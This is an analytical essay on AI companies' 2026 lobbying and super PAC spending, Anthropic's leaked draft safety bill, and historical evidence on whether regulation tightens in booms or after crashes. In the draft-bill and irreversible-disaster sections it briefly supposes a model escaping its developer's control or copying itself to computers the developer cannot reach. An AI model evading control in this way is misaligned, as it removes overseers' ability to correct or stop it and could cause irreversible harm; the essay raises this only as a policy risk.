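The Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, they therefore spent close to twice what Congress gave the AI Safety Institute in 2024, which was at most $10 million.

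These sums are small for companies of this size, as lobbying spending usually is. Zingales notes that Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or two cents for every $100 of revenue. One explanation is that companies often face little organised opposition and can win cheaply. Another is that they have other means of persuasion, such as the prospect of a well-paid job for an official who leaves government. Zingales concludes that corporate power should be measured by the rules companies get, not by what they spend.

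The three companies also don't all want the same rules, and POGO points out that some favour more oversight. More AI lobbying therefore doesn't necessarily mean more lobbying against regulation.

Election spending is much larger, and most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the crypto and AI industries' combined spending on the midterms at $250 million. Most of it came from crypto companies' committees, which spent $170 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). AI committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which takes the figure from White's tracker.

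The AI money came mainly from two networks that disagree about regulation. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

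Some of the spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting, says Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### What the election money bought

The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and he finished second.

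Bores's defeat seems only a partial win for the money against regulation. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what was spent against him. (Sledge's total for both sides is a little lower, at $21.3 million.) The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent but did not gain a supporter of light regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

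The campaign may still have worked as a threat. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of opposition in the next election. White argues that much of the leverage of crypto committees comes from legislators' fear of them, and the same could be true of AI committees. Election results would not show how many bills legislators were too afraid to introduce. But legislators will probably also remember the $15 million on the other side.

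After the primaries, the AI committees became more cautious. Sledge calculated at the end of October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White lists the main races, and some of them had already drawn AI money in the primaries.

| Race | AI money | How the committee spent it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million | Leading the Future, for a Republican | Lost |
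| Michigan, Senate | $1 million | Alliance for a Better Future, for a Republican | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 | Public First, for a Republican in the primary | Lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 | Alliance for a Better Future, for a Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000 | Guardrails Alliance, against a Republican | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 | Public First, against a Republican | Won |

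Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. Stan puts the South Carolina figure higher, at $4.8 million. The Democrat who won there had called the Republican, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline".

The Democrat won every one of these races. Money for stronger regulation was spent supporting the losing Republican in Alabama and opposing the losing Republican in Colorado. The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a good year for Democrats, who took control of Congress, and that a few million dollars couldn't change that. The results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the Democratic victories partly to anger about data centres, so AI may have hurt these candidates for reasons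 that had little to do with who paid for their advertisements.

Crypto's largest defeat suggests how little even a huge sum can do. In 2024 the crypto network Fairshake took credit when Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, lost his Senate seat in Ohio. Brown won in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, nearly as much as all the AI committees spent nationwide.

The local ballots on data centres are better evidence about AI itself, because voters were deciding on the buildings rather than choosing between parties. Stan reports that data centres lost in 40 of 41 measures. People who support limits on data centres may not support limits on models, but the results show that a rich industry can lose almost everywhere when people vote directly on something they can see.

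### How the industry reads the results

Fairshake gives a much more favourable account. A spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White objects that most of those candidates were going to win anyway. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Backing safe candidates can be worth the money. As White notes, it can reward or win the loyalty of legislators who will vote on the industry's rules for years. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. A committee that cares more about access to legislators than about changing who gets elected could reasonably count this as a success.

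AI companies have been less positive about their own results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". However, Public First's own money comes largely from the industry, and most of the Republicans it backed in close races seem to have lost too. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it started with.

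### The position in Congress

The AI industry can lose elections and still get its way on rules. By a count that POGO cites, members of the outgoing Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. Yet in late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only one with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

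Lobbying against regulation can't fully explain this, because some of the industry was asking for rules. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described technology companies' increasingly urgent warnings about AI and the reluctance of Congress and President Trump to act on them. Companies that want no new federal law have an advantage, because a bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the White House, while its opponents need to stop it at only one of them.

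In June, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Other proposals are now usually compared with Trahan and Obernolte's bill, the FRONTIER Act.

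The new Congress wants to do more to regulate AI, but President Trump prefers light regulation and can veto its bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for a modest compromise. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible.

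By the time of the election, Congress had passed neither the national rulebook that Leading the Future wanted nor the federal safeguards that Public First wanted. If the best test of companies' power is the rules they get, as Zingales suggests, the industry has so far gained mostly delay, and it's unclear how much its spending contributed to that delay.

### Why voters' attention matters

Pepper Culpepper's idea of "quiet politics" helps explain why the industry could lose so many ballots and still have a strong position in Washington. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Takeover law is technical and few voters care about it, so politicians had little to gain from mastering it and tended to defer to managers, who knew the subject. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever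 party governed. When voters follow an issue, politicians can lose their seats over it, and the managers' expertise counts for less.

Most lobbying in Washington concerns a small number of issues. Lincoln cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech, who found that the busiest tenth of issues attracted more than 60% of interest groups' activity and the quietest half less than 3%. Corporations were most dominant on the issues with the fewest active groups. That fits Culpepper's argument, though the research covers only which groups lobbied, not whether they got the policies they wanted.

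A law can also attract wide public attention when it passes but little when officials apply it. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led the US Securities and Exchange Commission to adopt a rule that made it easier for large shareholders to nominate company directors. Zingales recounts how the Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, sued and won because the agency had not properly analysed costs and benefits. The agency could have done the analysis and tried again, but it dropped the rule. Zingales also cites a finding that regulators were about 45% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied. Those banks may also have had better lawyers or fewer violations, so lobbying may not be the cause.

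The AI issues that drew the most public attention, especially data centres, went badly for the industry in 2026, as Culpepper would predict. There is much less evidence about issues that drew little attention, partly because successful quiet lobbying is hard to see from outside. A leak in October gave a rare view of it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators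 would register with the Commerce Department and examine AI companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes two further provisions. A federal judge, rather than an agency, would decide whether to stop a model, and the law would override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting.

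Critics objected to almost exactly these details. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Hashim also feared that a weak law would use up the political opportunity for a stronger one. Anthropic replied that the draft contained sensible policies it had openly advocated since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, added that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legal form. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that when a company circulates a bill, people take it to be asking for what the bill contains.

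Anthropic said within four days of the leak that it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). This fits Culpepper's theory, except that the people who objected were specialists and campaigners, not ordinary voters. Once they could read the text, a fairly small group was enough to get the company to agree to revise it. Anthropic may also have been unusually sensitive to criticism from safety advocates, because its reputation depends on them more than its competitors' do.

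The draft matters because it came from the part of the industry that supports regulation. A company can sincerely want a law and still prefer a version that is easy to comply with. The two camps' demands also overlap, since Leading the Future wants federal law to override state laws and Anthropic's draft would have overridden some of them. Where both camps want the same thing, no wealthy AI company has a reason to fund the opposing side.

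### Would explosive growth keep voters watching?

AI would almost certainly stay in the news if output tripled in four years. People would see jobs disappear, new power stations go up and a few companies become enormously rich. According to POGO, Americans already worry about unemployment, electricity prices, loneliness and threats to humanity's survival, and faster growth would make several of these concerns more pressing.

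However, public attention hurts an industry only while the public disagrees with it. If growth gave most people a financial stake in AI, as royalties gave Pennsylvania landowners a stake in shale gas, the industry could win favourable rules even when the public was paying attention, and would have less need for quiet politics.

Even voters who are hostile to the AI industry can follow only so many policy questions. Suppose a government settles 20 questions about AI each year and voters follow three of them. If growth raises the number of questions to 200 and voters still follow three, the share they don't follow rises from 85% to 98.5%. Public pressure might then get a law passed but leave companies and officials to work out nearly everything in it.

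Organised groups could follow some of these questions on voters' behalf, as safety advocates did with Anthropic's draft. AI might also help them, since a small charity could use it to check every amendment for hidden exemptions. But companies could use the same tools to write more amendments, and nobody knows which side would gain more. Much of the money on the pro-regulation side also comes from AI companies and their employees. Zingales notes that as an industry becomes more concentrated, it has fewer conflicting interests within it. If growth left one or two dominant companies, the rivalry that now leads AI companies to fund both sides of the debate could disappear.

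Growth could even reopen questions that a law had already settled. If Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion in damage became law and the economy then grew by 30% a year for ten years, $1 billion would be as large relative to output as about $72 million is today. The government could then stop models over much smaller risks, relative to the economy, than the drafters had in mind, and AI companies would have good reason to ask Congress to raise the threshold. Few voters would notice an amendment that changed one number, though it could determine which models the government could stop.

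## Are rules tightened in booms or after crashes?

In finance, which has the longest record, governments have mostly loosened rules during booms and tightened them after crashes. If the same pattern held for AI, rules would stay weak while the boom lasted. But the evidence comes from booms that ended badly, and a large study of elections suggests voters accept reform more readily when the economy is growing.

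### Ten booms that ended in crashes

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018) compares ten financial booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing crash of 2008. Dagher started with the economists Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber's list of the ten greatest bubbles. He dropped three of them, including the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s, treated the housing bubbles of the 2000s as separate cases, and added the British crash of 1825. For each boom, he used other scholars' accounts to judge whether the government was weakening or strengthening its financial rules and supervision.

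In nearly every case the government weakened the rules, usually in the five years before the crash. Many governments also subsidised home loans or other borrowing, and most ignored officials who warned of trouble. After the crash the ruling party usually lost power, and its successors passed stricter laws and often created new agencies. Sweden, which had a banking crisis in the early 1990s, fits the pattern least well. It freed its banks from old restrictions but kept supervising them properly, and its reforms after the crisis were milder.

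Some rules that followed a crash lasted only until a later boom. The Bubble Act, which made it very hard to form a company with tradable shares, stayed in force for a century after the South Sea crash. Parliament repealed it in June 1825, at the height of the next great boom and a few months before the next crash. The US Congress separated ordinary banking from investment banking in 1933 and removed the separation in 1999, shortly before the dot-com crash. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) points out that Congress most recently loosened the rules in 2018, when it relaxed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 for all but the largest banks.

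Parliament passed the Bubble Act before the 1720 crash, because the South Sea Company wanted to stop newer companies from competing for investors' money. So rules can tighten during a boom if a leading company wants them to. A large AI company might similarly welcome a licence that its smaller competitors couldn't afford.

Regulators' budgets often followed the same cycle. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's budget grew steadily from 1985 to 1995, stayed flat after adjusting for inflation while share prices soared, and grew rapidly after the crash. Staffing across US financial regulators fell almost continuously from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s. The government had more money in those years, but little of the extra money went to financial regulators.

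The main weakness of this evidence is that Dagher studied only booms that crashed. Suppose governments loosen rules in 50 booms and tighten them in another 50, and that a boom has a 40% chance of crashing after loosening and a 10% chance after tightening. There will be 25 crashes, 20 of them after loosening. Someone who looks only at the crashes will conclude that governments loosen rules in four out of five booms, when they actually loosen them in half. Historians also wrote most of the accounts after the crash, when they were looking for mistakes that might have caused it.

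The finding that governments tighten rules after a crash is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on what happened in booms that ended quietly. But the crashes behind it were some of the worst in history, and smaller ones may lead to smaller rule changes. In World Bank surveys between 2001 and 2011, countries tightened bank rules more when a crisis had cost taxpayers more.

Loosening rules may not always make a crash more likely. Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni (2021), in *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps*, used data on 138 countries from 1996 to 2017 and found that crises were more common under moderately strict regulation than under very loose or very strict regulation. They suggest this is because partly deregulated banks can take more risks but can't yet spread them over many kinds of investment. This problem has no obvious equivalent in AI.

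### Light-touch regulation in Britain

Britain's banking boom, which isn't among Dagher's ten cases, followed much the same course. In 1997 the new Labour government announced it would move bank supervision from the Bank of England to a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Parliament instructed the FSA to consider London's competitiveness when making rules. By 2006 financial companies were paying roughly a quarter of Britain's corporation tax.

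Ministers pressed the regulator, the FSA, to do less. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that respectable companies saw it as "hugely inhibiting". Later that year Gordon Brown, the finance minister, promised business leaders "not just a light touch but a limited touch". When the American exchange Nasdaq tried to buy the London Stock Exchange in 2006, Parliament passed a law to prevent a takeover from bringing in stricter American rules.

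The FSA supervised individual banks lightly. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, grew quickly on money borrowed from other financial institutions, and in 2006 the FSA decided to give it a full review only every three years. That funding dried up in 2007, and customers queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a major British bank since the nineteenth century. A year later the government had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland, one of the largest banks in the world. About half a dozen FSA staff had been supervising it in 2007. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman during the crisis, later wrote that tougher supervision beforehand would have brought complaints that the FSA was harming London's competitiveness.

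After Labour lost the 2010 election, the new government abolished the FSA and returned bank supervision to the Bank of England. In 2013, Parliament required the largest banks to separate ordinary deposits from riskier trading. In 2023, it gave the regulators a new objective of supporting growth and competitiveness, secondary to keeping banks safe.

### The Irish banking boom

After a series of reforms that started in 1987, Ireland's economy grew by about 6% a year until 2000. Real house prices then kept climbing, and by 2006 were almost three times their 1996 level. The government continued to give tax breaks to developers and buyers, and housing construction grew from about 5% of national income to 15%.

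Ireland created a new financial regulator in 2003, in the middle of this boom. Scandals over fraud and tax evasion had led an official commission to recommend a fully independent one in 1999, but the government and the central bank resisted. The new regulator was instead part of the central bank, and it set broad principles and let banks decide how to meet them. It had the power to make bank directors certify that they were obeying the rules, but decided not to use it after the industry objected. It also knew about weak controls at Anglo Irish Bank and did little about them. By 2006 almost two thirds of new mortgages covered at least 90% of the home's price, and almost a third covered all of it.

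Ireland's central bank spent more on staff throughout the boom, so a lack of money doesn't explain the failure. The government wanted light regulation, and the extra staff worked under that policy. An AI regulator whose budget grew with the economy could fail in the same way.

Irish house prices fell by half, and the country needed a bailout from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. In 2010 Ireland merged the regulator fully into the central bank, which began supervising banks much more closely. In 2011 Fianna Fáil, which had governed during the boom, suffered the worst defeat of any Irish government. By 2013 new laws had strengthened the central bank's powers to deal with failing banks and punish offenders.

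### Booms that make governments popular

A government may also leave a boom alone because the boom is making it popular. *Political Booms, Financial Crises* (Herrera, Ordoñez and Trebesch, 2020) studied banking crises in 62 countries between 1984 and 2010. It measured popularity with a commercial index of government stability, which also reflects cabinet unity and support in parliament. In emerging economies, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index roughly doubled the chance of a banking crisis, even after allowing for how fast lending was growing. The index rose by an average of 54% in those economies in the five years before major crises.

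In advanced economies the index had fallen by an average of 21.5% before major crises, and popularity did not predict crises. Herrera and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which voters can't tell whether a boom comes from good policy or from speculation. If the government restricts lending, voters infer that the boom comes from speculation and think less of the government. A government is most tempted to leave the boom alone when voters are still unsure how competent it is, which is more often the case in emerging economies.

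In Mexico, one of their examples, President Carlos Salinas privatised the banks without regulating them properly, and lending to the private sector rose from less than 10% of the economy in 1988 to nearly 35% in 1994. Salinas's approval rating rose from about 50% to 80%, and the governing party won the 1994 election. Mexico's largest financial crisis began a few weeks after the new president took office.

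The statistical result is weak evidence about the United States, which is an advanced economy, but the reasoning may still apply there. A president who took credit for an AI boom would find it awkward to announce that the models behind it were dangerous.

Almasi and colleagues show how elections could make governments overreact in both directions. In their model, competent politicians know how risky a new financial product is, but voters don't. To prove their competence, these politicians loosen rules too much when the product is fairly safe and tighten them too much when it is risky. The effect is stronger when voters are more polarised. Voters probably find the risks of an AI model at least as hard to judge as those of a financial product.

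### Why reform might need a crisis

Countries often put off a reform that everyone agrees they need. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explain the delay as a war of attrition, in which each group waits for another to give in and bear most of the cost. In France after the First World War, all the main parties agreed that the government had to close its budget deficit. Conservatives wanted higher taxes on goods, which would fall mostly on the poor, and Socialists wanted to tax wealth. Years of deadlock brought inflation and drove money out of the country. The plan that succeeded in 1926, under Raymond Poincaré, closely resembled one he had proposed two years earlier.

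In the model, no group knows how much the delay is hurting the others. A group holds out as long as the expected gain from waiting exceeds the cost. The expected gain is the chance that a rival will give in, multiplied by what the group would then save.

Suppose two groups have to share a cost of 100. The group that gives in pays 80 and the other pays 20, so outlasting the other group saves 60. Each group thinks the other has a 10% chance of giving in within a year, so the expected benefit of waiting a year is 6. If waiting costs each group 4 a year, both will wait. If they are right about the 10%, the deadlock will last a little over five years on average and cost them about 42 in total, on top of the original 100.

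Now suppose a crisis raises each group's loss from waiting to 12 a year. Waiting is still worth only 6, so it is no longer worthwhile. Even if the two groups take a year to settle, they lose a total of 24 instead of 42. Drazen and Grilli (1990), in *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms*, reach a similar conclusion about very high inflation, which can leave a country better off by ending a conflict over reform. But a crisis helps only if it ends the conflict. If the deadlock lasted five years at the higher rate of loss, the two groups would lose 120.

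Drazen and Grilli also found that protecting people from inflation, for example by linking wages to prices, delays reform. Explosive growth might delay AI policy in the same way. If rising incomes reduced the harm from waiting from 4 to 1, each group would hold out even if it thought the other had only a 2% chance of giving in.

Growth could also end the deadlock by giving the government money to compensate the losing side. Suppose the government pays half of the loser's 80. Winning by holding out is then worth only 20, and a 10% chance of that is worth 2 a year, less than the original waiting cost of 4. Both groups then have a reason to settle without a crisis. This fits Alesina and Drazen's finding that groups delay longer when they expect a more unequal division of the cost. Compensation would work only if the government had managed to tax the growth.

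The American argument over AI resembles a war of attrition in some ways. Many in the industry want a federal law that overrides state rules, and safety groups want strong federal safeguards in return. Each side may hope for better terms later. But companies that prefer no federal law are happy to wait.

Deadlocks can also end without a crisis. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) found that countries were more likely to bring large deficits and inflation under control in a crisis, but also when a new government took office or when one party had a large majority. The United States will have a new Congress in 2027, but the same president can still veto its bills.

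### Do voters prefer reform in good times?

*Structural Reforms and Elections* (Alesina, Furceri and colleagues, 2020) found that voters punish governments for major reforms made when the economy is weak. In 327 elections in 66 democracies between 1973 and 2014, governing parties that made a major reform in an election year lost about 2.7 percentage points of the vote on average, and about 4 points when the economy was weak. Voters did not punish reforms made in an expansion and in some cases rewarded them, probably because they judge a recent reform by the current state of the economy, although its effects take years to arrive.

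*Navigating the Treacherous Political Economy of Structural Reform* (Furceri, Ostry and colleagues, 2024) advises politicians to reform early in their term and while the economy is strong. Governments nevertheless made most of these reforms in recessions, apparently because events forced them to.

However, these results are mainly about liberalising reforms, such as lower tariffs or rules that make it easier to dismiss workers. A new AI safety rule is a restriction, so the timing of its costs and benefits would be different. On average, liberalising reforms raised output only after about four years, while restrictions lowered it at once. Voters might also never notice the main benefit of a safety rule, because they can't see the accidents it prevents.

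Alesina and colleagues looked separately at 620 restrictions and 1,772 liberalisations. Governments introduced restrictions more often in expansions than in weak economies, unlike the governments in Dagher's study. Voters punished governments for restrictions introduced in recessions and rewarded them for those introduced in expansions, except in election years. But the estimates for major restrictions are mostly extrapolation, because the average restriction in an election year was about a twentieth of the size the study counts as major.

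Many of the restrictions were also quite unlike safety rules. They included higher tariffs, controls on moving money abroad and stronger job protection. The study's index counts an independent bank supervisor as a step towards liberalisation, so some of the reforms that Dagher describes would count as loosening. The results suggest that a boom doesn't make new restrictions unpopular in general, but they provide little evidence about rules aimed at the industry behind the boom.

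The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Alesina and colleagues measured how voters treated governments that reformed, while Dagher recorded what governments did after a crash. By then voters had often replaced the government they blamed, and the new one could tighten rules without taking responsibility for the recession.

### How a reform window opens

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why some proposals suddenly become law after years of neglect. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes his theory, in which problems, proposals and politics are three "streams" that develop independently. An event makes people see a problem. Specialists have already been working on proposals, sometimes for unrelated reasons. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A reform window opens when the three streams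 meet, and it usually closes once attention moves elsewhere.

Proposals have to be ready before a crash because a workable law takes longer to write than public attention lasts. In 2007, before most people had noticed the financial crisis, the law professor Elizabeth Warren proposed a federal agency to protect consumers from dangerous loans. Congress created one three years later in the Dodd-Frank Act.

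An older example is closer to AI safety. In autumn 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It became law in June 1938, with an added requirement that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it.

### What might open a window for AI?

An AI accident would most resemble the 1937 case if investigators could trace the harm to a particular model. Suppose a model helped criminals shut down several hospitals, and its developer had skipped a test that would have revealed the danger. The public would see a problem that a testing law could fix. If AI instead caused thousands of small errors in medical records, people might never connect them, even if more patients died.

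Congress already has several proposals, including the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill. That makes a quick response to an accident more likely than it was a few years ago, but legislators in a hurry may adopt whichever text is ready. Explosive growth would help AI companies influence that text, since they could pay more lawyers to draft bills in advance. Shakeel Hashim worries that a weak law could use up the opportunity for a stronger one, and that risk would then be greatest after an accident.

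Mass job loss would probably create an opportunity to pass different policies. People who had lost their jobs would want income, retraining or limits on automation, and politicians would look for proposals that provided them. A rule requiring tests of models' hacking skills would not help unemployed people, although anger at AI companies might help it pass. If output kept growing while jobs disappeared, the government could have more money to spend than after a banking crisis.

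A crash in AI shares would lead to safety rules even less directly, because it would show that investors had paid too much, not that the models were dangerous. In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and Enron and other companies were found to have been hiding losses. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for auditors and company accounts but did not regulate the internet. Dagher judges that the crash had little effect on elections, partly because it mostly hurt well-off shareholders who had not borrowed to invest. An AI crash would probably have larger political effects if it brought down banks that had lent money for data centres.

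The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 has been much smaller so far. The Nasdaq dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Chip shares fell further, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026) reports that a chip-share index lost a quarter of its value in October and November.

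The politics of regulation seems to have affected share prices more than the reverse. The drop on 5 November came two days after the midterm elections. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and that the Democrats' victory might slow data-centre construction. Neither the election result nor the drafting of the main AI bills in Congress can have been a response to the drop, because both came earlier. It is too soon to know how the drop will affect the next Congress.

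A crash could help either supporters or opponents of regulation. Weaker AI companies would have less to spend on politics, and voters might be less impressed by promises of growth. But opponents could argue that even the prospect of stricter rules had cost people part of their pensions. China withdrew its draft limits on spending in online games within weeks after game companies' shares fell. A crash would also cut tax revenue in places such as California, just when the government had most reason to expand oversight.

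### If the first disaster can't be undone

Governments could learn from financial crashes because countries recovered from them. Each crash destroyed wealth and jobs, but the government could still change the rules and the economy could grow again. Countries might not recover from some AI disasters. A model might help someone create a virus that spreads around the world, or copy itself to computers that its developer can't reach.

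Suppose one in ten serious AI accidents would be irreversible. A government that waits for the first accident to act accepts a 10% chance of permanent damage. If reform becomes politically possible only after three accidents, the chance rises to 27%. Nobody knows the real figure, but the risk grows with each accident that happens before the government acts.

Even after a disaster that a country could survive, new rules might arrive late. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act almost two years after the worst of the 2008 crisis, and agencies had completed only 267 of the 390 rules it required by the end of 2015. In the time between the crisis and the end of 2015, an economy growing at 30% a year would become nearly seven times as large, and its most capable AI models would probably be very different from the ones that caused the disaster.

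The timing of the first serious accident therefore matters a lot. If Jones is right that AI's dangers will arrive before most of its benefits, a limited accident might allow governments to tighten the rules before the industry gains the full political power that explosive growth would give it. But governments can't count on the first accident being limited. In 1937, inspectors found and seized most of the remaining poisonous medicine. Regulators could not do the same with a dangerous model that its developer had already published for anyone to download.

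## When has fast growth been followed by stronger regulation?

Governments have sometimes tightened rules without waiting for a financial crash. The United States did so after 1900 and again in the late 1960s, and Japan did so in 1970, when its economy was growing by about 10% a year. But in all three cases, effective rules came more than a decade after the first clear evidence of harm, and growth was only one of several reasons for them. More generally, Shleifer observes in *Efficient Regulation* (2010) that Americans and Europeans are much richer than they were a century ago and also live under far more regulation.

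### Why richer voters might ask for more regulation

Economists often treat clean air as something people want more of as they get richer. A family with money to spare is more likely to accept higher prices to save a river than one that can barely afford food. Franzen and Meyer, in *Environmental Attitudes in Cross-National Perspective*, tested this idea on international surveys from 1993 and 2000. Within countries, people with higher incomes worried more about the environment, and people in rich countries worried more than people in poor ones. However, four of the nine questions in their measure asked whether respondents would pay higher prices or taxes or make similar sacrifices, which people with high incomes can agree to more easily.

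Support for regulation may rise more slowly than the economy if it depends on values as well as income. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argues in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (2007) that people form their basic values while growing up and mostly keep them. Those who grew up poor or in danger give priority to economic growth and public order, while those who grew up feeling secure care more about free expression and the quality of life. In six Western European countries in 1970, people who put growth and order first outnumbered the other group by more than twelve to one among those over 65, but were the smaller group among those aged 18 to 25. Surveys over the next thirty years showed that the young did not adopt their grandparents' values as they aged.

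Politics therefore changes mainly as one generation replaces another. Inglehart expects the first people raised in prosperity to start voting ten or fifteen years after it begins. If the economy grew 30% a year, it would by then be 14 to 51 times as large.

Prosperity also isn't the only reason people care about pollution. *The globalization of environmental concern and the limits of the postmaterialist values* (2008) cites a 1992 Gallup survey of 24 countries in which concern was often lower in richer countries. In *Public Support for Environmental Protection* (1995), Inglehart compared 43 countries and found that people in some poor ones were also very willing to make financial sacrifices for the environment. He attributed this to the dirty water and polluted cities they faced every day. So people may demand regulation because they have become richer, because pollution has become worse,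 or both, and fast industrial growth tends to increase wealth and pollution together.

AI safety doesn't fit this theory neatly. Inglehart lists physical security, along with economic growth, as a priority for people who feel insecure. So someone who fears an AI-assisted attack on the power grid may want strict rules without having become richer.

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues more broadly that people become more tolerant, more committed to fairness and more attached to democracy when their living standards are rising. He says this depends on the rise itself, not only on how rich they already are, so people even in a rich country can become meaner when most of them stop getting ahead. Friedman blames the stagnation of American middle-class incomes from the 1970s to the early 1990s for part of that period's hostility to immigrants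 and welfare recipients. In a talk on the book, he also linked growth to generous public support for the poor.

The argument is about attitudes and institutions in general and includes little about regulators. The Great Depression is also a large exception, which the book acknowledges. Incomes collapsed, yet the United States created Social Security and began to regulate its stock markets.

For AI, the most important condition in Friedman's argument is that a clear majority shares in the growth. In the invented economy described earlier, output doubled but total wages didn't rise. If workers there received nothing from the owners of capital or the government, Friedman's argument would give no reason to expect them to become more generous or public-spirited.

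### When companies outgrow the courts

A demand for protection can be met through the courts rather than by a regulator. In nineteenth-century America, people harmed by a railway or factory were supposed to sue it. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) explains why lawsuits stopped working as companies grew, and why inspectors replaced judges.

In their model, a company can pay for a precaution that makes an accident less likely. To make it do so, the government can either let courts impose a large penalty after an accident, or require the precaution and fine companies that inspectors catch without it. The company can "subvert" either system by bribing or intimidating officials, or by hiring enough lawyers to delay a case for years. It does this whenever subversion is cheaper than the penalty.

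Suppose, to simplify, that the precaution always prevents the accident. The smallest penalties that persuade the company to pay for it are then

$$F_{\text{court}} = \frac{SC}{P} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{inspector}} = \frac{SC}{p}$$

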